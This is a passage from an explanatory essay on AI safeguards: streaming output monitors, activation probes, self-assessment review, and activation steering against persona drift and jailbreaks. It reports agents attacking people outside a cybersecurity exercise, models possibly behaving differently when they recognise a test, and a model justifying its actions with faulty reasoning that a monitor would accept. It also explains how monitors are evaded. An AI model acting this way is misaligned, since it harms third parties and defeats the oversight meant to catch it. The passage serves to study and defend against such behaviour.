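The contrast between 21% of the original runs and all of these replays suggests that much of the variation arises early. By the time the summary contained a nearly finished plan, the outcome was almost settled. The comparison is rough, because the replays began from the worst run and the 21% includes less serious actions. Still, a safeguard that compared several continuations sampled after that summary would have found no disagreement.

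An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a section telling the agent not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 samples. Placing a safeguard before the harmful action therefore helped, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an action that nobody can undo. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Developers would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's request, where it might work better.

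Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to attack someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
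| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Like Anthropic's average for malicious coding requests, the 60% does not show whether Mythos 5 would attack in the same scenarios every time. The zeros do not rule out rare attacks either, since a model with no attacks in 300 independent runs could still have a true attack rate of up to about 1%.

When they stopped, five of the eight models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. The other three, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% might therefore be higher in an environment with fewer obstacles. Restrictions in the environment can also prevent attacks that the model's own judgement would not.

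Some models may have behaved differently because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% rate may not reflect its behaviour on the real internet. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models' lower rates come from better alignment or better recognition of tests.

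The replays also revealed a problem for any check that relies on the agent's own account of its actions. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with weak evidence that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic had a similar incident of its own with Mythos 5. Anthropic's offline monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in that incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions.

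## Monitoring a response while it is being written

A streaming monitor scores a response while the model is still producing it and can stop it partway through. This avoids the drawbacks of filtering only the request or only the finished text, but the monitor has to judge incomplete text.

### From a score to a block

Anthropic has built monitors of this kind to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The "constitution" in the title is a written set of rules used to create training examples.

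The earliest version used one classifier to read the request and another to read the response alone. But the same sentence can be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. "Mix equal parts and leave it overnight" is fine as an answer about bread dough but not about explosives. Attackers exploited this, so the researchers switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request.

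The exchange classifier is a small language model trained only for this task. It scores the request before the main model starts to answer, then scores the response in batches of new tokens, each in the context of everything before it. It reuses its computation from earlier batches, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole exchange each time. Once a score passes a threshold, the system blocks the rest of the response.

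Setting the threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept. Cunningham and colleagues usually set it so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A lower threshold would catch more harm but also block more legitimate work. As Mike Loukides of the technology publication O'Reilly Radar points out, no setting catches every danger without false alarms.

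The threshold can also differ between users. Anthropic may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies, according to one of its support pages. The model could therefore write the same response for two people, and only one of them would see it.

Products differ in what they show the user after a flag. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, Claude Fable 5 passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. A separate safeguard silently gave worse answers to people whom Anthropic suspected of building competing models, until complaints led the company to promise a visible version. When a safeguard is silent, users can't tell whether it caused a poor answer or whether the answer reflects ordinary variation between runs. A flag can also leave the response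 unchanged. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a classifier for suicide and self-harm that adds a banner with sources of human support.

### A cascade and a probe

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the accurate one. The smaller classifier screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the accurate one, which determines whether to refuse. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms only lead to a closer check.

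If the accurate classifier costs one unit per exchange, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units on average. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that because it reads everything. The researchers therefore replaced it with something cheaper still, a linear probe that uses activations the main model has already computed. At each token t, the probe calculates

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

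where aₜ is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to give the score zₜ. The second line (the sigmoid function) turns the score into a probability of harm. A score of −4 means 1.8%, 0 means 50% and 4 means 98.2%.

Probes need very little computation. In the researchers' example, which uses the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

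Scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training the researchers average each score with the 15 before it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and every token in a summary of a crime novel scores −4, except for the word "poison", which scores 20. The average over 16 tokens is −2.5, so the response continues, whereas without averaging it would have been stopped at "poison".

Averaging also delays detection. If the text turns harmful and every new token scores 4, the average doesn't rise above 0 until the ninth harmful token. In live use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average:

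mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁

Here mₜ is the running average and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest score counts. The computer only needs to store mₜ₋₁ instead of the last 16 scores.

A probe that scores unfinished text is also difficult to train because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful response may begin with several harmless sentences. If two responses share an opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. A position with an average of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The weighting also heavily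 penalises confident false alarms, which in live use would cut off legitimate answers.

In the production version, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

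### Cost, refusals and attacks

| System | Computation, compared with the earliest version | Production traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production version with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

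The production version uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the two-stage cascade. The reduction comes partly from the architecture and partly from newer models and better engineering.

The 0.05% refusal rate, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a shadow deployment in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without acting on it. It includes any exchanges that should have been refused. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025, but the table gives a fairer comparison. In the table, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the production version refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

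False alarms also add up across monitors. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. If ten classifiers each stopped a different 0.05% of traffic, together they would stop 0.5%.

The researchers paid testers to look for a single attack that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as serious if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one serious attack, after 30 hours of work. No tester got answers that detailed to all eight questions.

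These are good results, but the counts are small. If the production version were as vulnerable as the earliest one and every attempt had the same chance of success, a result at least this good would happen about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight serious attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earliest. If they were all equally vulnerable, a result at least this good would happen less than 5% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and bounties changed between tests. Outside the bounty programme, experts found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked on most of the target questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

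### Gemini's probes and Qwen3Guard

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose this problem partly because these requests closely resemble those from people defending computer systems. Their probes read only the user's prompt, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they act before the response begins and can't react to what the model writes.

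Long prompts caused the most trouble. Averaging scores over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful passage. For example, if 20 harmful tokens score 10 and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is about −0.98. Probes that learn which tokens to emphasise raised too many false alarms on long prompts. One solution averages the scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so that a harmful passage counts the same in a long prompt as in a short one. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

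Kramár and colleagues also use a cascade, but with two thresholds. A request passes if its probe score is below the lower threshold and triggers the safeguard if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the requests in between. When the judge decided about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error rate than the probe or the judge alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini, but the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

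Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a separate model that reads text, so it doesn't need access to the activations of the model it protects. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions. One reads a finished response and writes a verdict. The other, the streaming version, labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe as it arrives, and flags the response only if two tokens in a row are controversial or unsafe. This rule has the same purpose as Anthropic's averaging, and it delays a flag by one token.

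Scoring token by token also saves computation. To monitor a 1,000-token response with the other version, the team would have to resubmit the growing text after every 32 tokens. Unless it reused earlier computation, the monitor would process nearly 17,000 tokens in total, compared with 1,000 for the streaming version.

To train the monitor, the researchers had to find the exact token at which each response became unsafe. They cut responses off at successive tokens and had several models continue each fragment. A token marked the start of the harm only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model also found the fragment itself unsafe. The judge was necessary because a harmless opening can still lead most models towards a harmful ending.

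### Live blocking and later review

A monitor can also work after the user has seen the response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it.

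This assessment takes little extra computation because the server still holds the model's computation for the whole conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at under 2%. It also reports that users don't see the assessment and that it is left out of the context for later turns.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment found 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed.

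A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for live blocking. It is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production classifiers flagged for any reason. The same rate can be acceptable when flagged responses are only sent to staff for review, because users still get their answers and staff can start with the most urgent cases.

Review can also combine evidence from many conversations. If someone has five harmful conversations and each has an independent 78% chance of being caught, self-assessment will flag at least one of them 99.9% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore help the reviewer, whereas they help an attacker against a live filter. False alarms also accumulate. A person with 100 ordinary conversations has a 63% chance of at least one, so a single flag is weak evidence about a user. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and sends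 accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

The same article reports that self-assessment worked poorly as a live block, cutting the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. A block shows attackers which message triggered it, so they can try something else. Silent review gives no such feedback, but the harmful response has already reached the user.

Self-assessment also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user had not authorised. Its reliability for this purpose is doubtful, because a model that deceives people in its answer could also lie in the assessment. Even an honest model may repeat in its assessment the mistake that led to the action, as Mythos 5 might have done after its attack in AISI's test.

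### How a filter changes variation

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a particular request in 20% of runs. A live monitor catches 95% of those responses and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others.

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response, blocked | 0.20 × 0.95 | 19% |
| Harmful response, shown | 0.20 × 0.05 | 1% |
| Other response, blocked | 0.80 × 0.001 | 0.08% |
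| Other response, shown | 0.80 × 0.999 | 79.92% |

Harm falls from 20% of runs to 1%. What happens to stability depends on what the model does in the other 80%.

If the model refuses in those runs, the user now sees a refusal or a block 99% of the time, and the filter cuts the chance that two runs give different decisions from 32% to 2%.

But suppose the model gives a harmless answer in the other 80%. This might happen with a question about a software flaw, where most answers explain the fix and some include working attack code. Without the filter, the user always got an answer and might not have noticed that its content varied between runs. With the filter, the user gets an answer in about 81% of runs and a block in the rest, so for 31% of pairs of runs, one is answered and the other is blocked.

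A monitor that reads only the request makes the same decision each time the same prompt arrives, apart from numerical differences and any randomness in a judge model. If it blocks the question about the software flaw, it also blocks the 80% of responses that would have been harmless, and if it allows the question, all the harmful responses get through. A monitor that reads the response can keep the harmless answers, but its decisions then vary with the model's responses.

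Backing up and trying again can preserve useful answers with fewer refusals. In the example, if the system kept generating new responses until the monitor accepted one, and the attempts were independent, the user would see a harmless answer 98.8% of the time and a harmful one 1.2% of the time. Refusals would disappear, but the rate of harmful answers would rise slightly from 1%, because each retry could produce a harmful answer that the monitor misses.

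Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this with the streaming Qwen3Guard. The system held back 40 tokens at a time, and after a flag it returned to an earlier point and steered the model towards a safer continuation, up to five times. With reasoning off, the share of responses that a judge considered safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model, mostly on harmful prompts. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average. About 14% of responses were still not considered safe, either because the monitor missed the harm or because the new attempts failed too.

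A filter's effect on one risky request is also a poor guide to its effect on ordinary traffic. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful and the same monitor screens a million responses. It would block 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so over 90% of its blocks would be mistakes. Most people who noticed a change in the model's behaviour would then have asked for nothing dangerous.

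### Whether the warning comes early enough

A live monitor is useful only if it reacts before the dangerous part of a response reaches the user, and attack success rates may not show whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges and counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point. By this measure, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. But a response flagged only at its last sentence would count as stopped, even though a user watching the text appear could already have read the rest. The researchers acknowledge that their method may underestimate the attack success rate.

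Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen3Guard's first flag with the first unsafe sentence, as marked by people, in 813 responses. In nearly 86% of them, the flag fell within that sentence. Detection was slower on 569 examples that included the model's reasoning, which is informal and harder to judge than a finished answer. The monitor caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of these examples, and caught it later or missed it in the rest.

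A system can make up for a slow monitor by holding text back. At 30 tokens per second, a 40-token buffer delays the text by 1.3 seconds and a 128-token buffer by 4.3 seconds. The first delay would hardly bother a reader, but the second would be noticeable in conversation. The delay matters less for an agent's commands, provided the software holds each command until the monitor has checked it.

A more ambitious idea is to detect a mistake before the model writes it. Ruddell (2026), in *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window*, reports such a signal in Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The experiments gave models arithmetic problems together with instructions that pushed them towards a wrong answer, such as treating 2 + 3 × 6 as 30. Ruddell then tracked a quantity called trajectory tension:

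ϱ = ‖a‖ / ‖v‖

Here v is the velocity of the model's activations (how fast they change), and a is their acceleration (how fast the velocity changes). A high value indicates an abrupt turn in the model's internal computation. In Phi-3-mini, tension rose at token 35 and the model settled on the wrong answer at token 92. The 57-token gap lasted about 1.9 seconds, enough time for software to intervene.

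The result depends on an unusual configuration. Ruddell used greedy decoding and switched off the chat template, the standard formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. With the template on, as in a normal chat product, Phi-3-mini settled on its answer at the fourth token, with no warning sign beforehand. With the template off and the temperature raised to 0.7, the detection rate fell to 34%.

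Of the models Ruddell tested, only Phi-3-mini gave a usable warning. In Phi-3-medium, the signal came one token after the answer was settled, and in Qwen2.5-72B without its template, it came 24 tokens after. In Llama-3.3-70B without its template, total tension was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so a detector built for Phi-3-mini would tend to flag correct answers.

Ruddell also looked for the signal in 72 tests designed to make models state false facts, but did not find it. Ruddell attributes this to a model having nothing to resist when it never learned the right answer. The tests can't confirm this, because Ruddell did not systematically record the responses, and some models may have corrected the false premise instead of accepting it.

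Each measurement also comes from a single run. Repeating the Phi-3-mini test on different hardware moved the window by only two tokens, which suggests the signal is real in that setting. Ruddell presents the result as a proof of concept, not a general constant. It gives no reason to expect a 57-token warning from a chatbot or an agent in ordinary use.

### When the monitor itself is unstable

A monitor is a trained model, so its decisions can vary for the same reasons as any other model's. Kramár and colleagues found large differences between probes that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights, so they trained many and kept the best. Retraining a service's monitor could therefore change its decisions even if nobody changed the policy.

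A monitor's verdicts are least stable on borderline content. Zhao and colleagues found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made the monitor reclassify some borderline content from unsafe to safe. They therefore created a "controversial" label for content on which differently trained models disagreed. A developer still has to decide whether to block this content, and the decision strongly affects the monitor's F1 score, which combines how much harm it finds with how often its flags are right. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 on one set of prompts when controversial content counted as unsafe and 76.0 when it counted as safe. On another set, the scores were 68.8 and 81.3. The best setting depends on what the people who labelled each test considered unsafe.

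Cutting off the text has a smaller average effect. The streaming Qwen3Guard scored about two points lower than the version that reads finished responses. Across the three model sizes, the streaming version lost an average of 2.5 points on English responses, but it also lost 1.2 on English prompts, which it reads in full. This suggests that seeing only part of a response lowers the score by little more than a point. As with the reworded questions, though, many individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions without much effect on the average.

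The evidence on how rewording affects monitors is less direct. Zhao and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may get harmful content past their monitor, but they don't measure how often this happens. Anthropic's red-teaming shows that at least some harmful exchanges escape detection when a determined person keeps changing their approach. It can't show how often ordinary rewording would change a monitor's decision on a legitimate request, which is what most users would care about.

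Verdicts can also change over time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 triggered a switch to a less capable model. A few days later, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic had said it was working to reduce false alarms of this kind, so the change was probably an improvement. But test results from the first day would have been out of date by the end of the week.

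## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering alters the numbers inside the network during generation, which changes the probabilities of the next tokens. It acts earlier than a monitor, which can block a response but doesn't change what the model was about to write.

### Finding a direction and adding it

A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to a model's activations. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describe a common way to make one. To promote honesty, for example, they might take the question "Is the sky often blue?" and run the model once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". They record the activations at one layer each time, subtract the second list from the first, and average the differences over 250 questions:

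s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

Here x is the question, y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the answer that doesn't, and a is the list of activations. The subtraction cancels much of what the two runs share, such as the topic, and leaves what distinguishes the answers. During generation, the software replaces the activations h with h + λs, where λ sets the strength of the change. The later layers then compute the logits from the altered activations.

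Unlike a lower temperature, steering can reverse a model's preference. Suppose the logit of "Sure" is 1 higher than the logit of "Sorry", so the model refuses 27% of the time. A steering vector that raises the logit of "Sorry" by 4 increases the refusal rate to 95%.

Constant steering adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the response needs it. Other methods first measure how far the activation h lies along a direction v of length 1. This projection, ⟨h, v⟩, is the same kind of dot product that a linear probe uses. A system can then steer only when the projection crosses a limit. If two tokens have projections of 2 and 7, constant steering with a strength of 3 moves them to 5 and 10. A rule with a lower limit of 5 moves the first to 5 and leaves the second unchanged. Feedback control measures repeatedly and adjusts the correction to the remaining error.

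### An axis for the assistant character

Training gives a chat model a default character, the helpful assistant, but the model can gradually move away from it, which is called persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early example from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of chat with itself.

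In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in activation space that tracks this drift in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles, ranging from "consultant" to "leviathan". Each model answered the same 240 questions in each role under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model picked out the responses in which the model actually took on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those responses.

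The researchers also collected 1,200 responses from each model in its default character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for these responses minus the average for all the roles the model fully played. A high projection on the axis means the model is close to its default character.

The researchers checked the axis with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction had roles such as "evaluator" and "consultant" at one end and fantastical characters at the other. The default assistant was close to the edge of the first group. The main direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean identical directions). The axis therefore reflects the main way the roles differ, not just the comparison the researchers chose.

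They then tested whether moving along the axis changes behaviour. When they steered models away from the assistant end, the models more often claimed to be human or gave themselves new names, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. They tested steering towards the assistant end on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of question came without a jailbreak. Constant steering significantly reduced harmful responses. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

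### Which conversations cause drift

To see whether models also drift without a jailbreak, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like discussions of emotional problems, and the philosophy of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, and repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user.

The models stayed in the assistant range throughout the coding and writing conversations, with only slight drift. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further towards the other end of the axis. This pattern appeared in all three models and with all three simulated users.

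The researchers then tested how well the user's latest message predicts the position of the model's next response on the axis. They turned each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fitted a regression. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous response. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end. The model drifted away from that end after users made emotional disclosures, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience.

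The figure for movement is low partly because a change in position depends on where the model was before, and the latest message may contain little information about that. Together, the two results suggest that the model's position mostly follows the current subject and does not build up steadily turn by turn. The conversation history still matters because it affects what the user writes next.

A model can therefore return to its default character when the subject changes. In one test, a jailbreak prompt assigned Qwen the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading. After several requests for practical explanations, Qwen's projection returned to the assistant range. Qwen then refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones. Its average position had recovered, but its choice between refusing and complying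 had become as inconsistent as possible across runs.

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, and *ContextEcho* (2026) measures drift in much longer sessions, including one of 1,242 turns in Anthropic's Claude Code. It pauses a session at 12 points, asks 25 test questions, and compares the responses with those given after filler text of equal length. On a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), responses in the 1,242-turn session scored an average of 0.72 points lower than those given after filler. Replacing the history with a summary did not eliminate the gap. Across 23 models, average gaps ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points.

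The comparison with filler shows that length alone did not cause the drift. The result also shows that little drift over 15 turns, as in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, does not guarantee little drift over 1,000. However, the score measures how much a response sounds like an assistant, so an agent that becomes terse after a day of debugging could score lower without being more dangerous.

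### Steering only past a limit

Lu and colleagues' safeguard, activation capping, keeps the projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a limit τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Although it is called a "cap", the limit here is a minimum for the projection. If the limit is 5 and the projection is 2, the difference is −3. The smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule subtracts −3v, which means it adds 3v. Because v has length 1, this raises the projection by 3, to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2 and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so the rule leaves the activations unchanged.

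The researchers set the limit at the 25th percentile of the projections of all their role-play and default responses. This is about the average for normal assistant responses, so the rule probably adjusts many ordinary responses as well as those that have drifted. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

With the best settings, harmful responses to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. There was almost no loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers chose these settings after comparing many combinations of layers and limits, which tends to make the chosen combination look better than it would on new tests.

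A 60% cut would reduce a harmful response rate of 65.3% to about 26%, and a rate of 88.5% to about 35%. Those baselines are the lowest and highest among the three models. The researchers capped only Qwen and Llama, so the reduced rates for those two should fall between about 26% and 35%. Even 26% is more than five times the highest rate without a jailbreak.

The average also does not show whether capping made decisions more consistent. Suppose every prompt had the same 88.5% chance of a harmful response before capping and a 35% chance afterwards. The chance that two runs of the same prompt give different outcomes would then rise from 20% to about 46%. If capping instead stopped all harmful responses to 60% of the vulnerable prompts and had no effect on the others, the average rate of harmful responses would fall by about the same amount, but decisions would become more consistent.

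The researchers also replayed several conversations in which drift had led to harm. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they had discovered a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama responded to a distressed user by encouraging suicidal thoughts. With capping, Qwen gave more measured answers about consciousness, and Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contacting other people. The replays used the original user messages, so they do not show how a person would have reacted to the safer responses.

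The study tested no frontier models and no models that reason at length before answering. Lu and colleagues also say that a single linear direction probably can't capture everything about the assistant character.

### When the same vector has opposite effects

A steering vector is an average over many examples, and its effect on a particular request can differ greatly from its average effect. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, summarises 2024 work by Tan and colleagues, who found that steering often worked on average but had little effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Steering did not change some behaviours at all. Vectors also worked less well when the prompts differed from those used to create them.

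Braun and colleagues investigated the causes with Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. They measured how steering changed the gap between the logits of the two answers. Steering moved the gap in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

A shift in the wrong direction makes the wanted answer less likely, but it makes another answer the more likely one only if the wanted answer was just slightly more likely before the shift.

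Averaging can produce these reversals. Suppose the wanted and unwanted answers differ by +4 along some direction for three-quarters of the questions and by −2 for the rest. The average difference is +2.5, so the steering vector pushes every response in the positive direction. That helps with most questions but pushes responses to the other quarter toward the unwanted answer.

Braun and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated. The format of the training prompts mattered much less, and none of the seven formats they tried was clearly better than the rest. They conclude that shifting activations by a constant amount in a single direction is too simple for many behaviours, which the network may represent along a curve or across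 several directions.

These experiments used a 2023 model and multiple-choice questions, so the one-in-three proportion may not apply to newer models or longer responses. Capping reduces the problem by leaving activations above the limit unchanged, but does not eliminate it, because every response below the limit still moves in the same direction.

Steering for one purpose can also weaken other safeguards. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* and found that steering towards an unrelated trait could make jailbreaks more or less likely to succeed. They attribute this to overlap between the steering vector and the direction associated with refusal. Refusals weaken when the vector points partly against this direction and strengthen when it points partly along it. The overlap strongly predicted the effect in every model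 except the smallest, and removing the overlapping part of the vector reduced the effect.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that even steering a model for a harmless purpose, such as producing a particular output format, can weaken its safeguards. A developer who adds a steering vector therefore needs to repeat the safety tests with steering on. Any probe that reads activations after steering has changed them also needs to be retested this way.

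### Measure, compare, correct

Control theory offers a way to adjust the strength of steering. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. A common design, the PID controller, bases its correction on three quantities.

The proportional term responds to the current error. If the target is 20°C and the room is at 18°C, it supplies twice as much heat as at 19°C. On its own, it never quite brings a cold room to the target, because at 20°C it would supply no heat and the room would cool again. The integral term adds up past errors, so the heating keeps increasing while the room is too cold. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which lets the controller reduce the heating before the room gets too hot.

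Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply these terms across the layers of a network. They argue that common steering methods use only the proportional term and therefore leave some error behind. Their steering vector for layer k is

u(k) = Kₚ r(k) + Kᵢ [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

where r(k) is the difference between the average activations for wanted and unwanted examples at layer k, and the three constants K set the weight of each term. If the differences at three successive layers were 4, 3 and 2, and the constants were 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the correction at the third layer would be 2 + 0.7 − 0.1, or 2.6. The proportional term alone would give 2.

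The researchers tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce offensive text. It cut the share of toxic responses from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama 3 8B. The best earlier methods reached 0.68% and 1.21%, so most of the improvement came from steering itself. The gain from the new controller was about as large as the variation between runs. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama. The researchers also used the method to override refusals, which shows that better control of activations can also serve harmful purposes.

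The method uses the mathematics of feedback, but it calculates the errors from training examples, not from the response in progress. The software then applies the resulting vectors to every response. These vectors may work well in general, but they can't adjust to an unexpected problem in a particular response.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, present a controller that does react to the response. Their method, CLABS, keeps the strength of the push fixed and decides at each token whether to apply it. It measures the projection of the current activations, rescales it to give an alignment score ŝₜ, and compares this with a target s*:

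eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κₚ eₜ + κᵢ ēₜ

Here eₜ is the current error, ēₜ is a running average of recent errors, and pₜ is the probability of steering at this token, kept between 0 and 1. The constants κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly the controller reacts to each error, and p₀ is the starting probability. A response that has been off target for many tokens therefore gets more steering than one with a single unusual word.

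Steering fewer tokens made the text more fluent. Eshraghi and colleagues applied a vector that reduces toxicity to Gemma 2 2B while it answered ordinary instructions. They measured the perplexity of its answers, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 41.2 with steering at every token, and 23.9 with CLABS, which selected about half of the tokens to steer. In a separate toxicity test, steering a random half of the tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, while CLABS lowered it by 0.24 with the same number of steered tokens. The choice of tokens therefore matters, but both models in the study were small base models, so the results may not apply to chat assistants.

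CLABS draws a random number at each token to decide whether to steer, so it can make even greedy decoding give different responses on different runs.

### What the stability proof covers

Eshraghi and colleagues prove that their controller is stable under a simplified model of how steering affects alignment. In this model, the next alignment score depends on the current one, the effect of any steering and random noise. The proof gives a range of settings for which the average error settles at a fixed value and the variation around it stays bounded.

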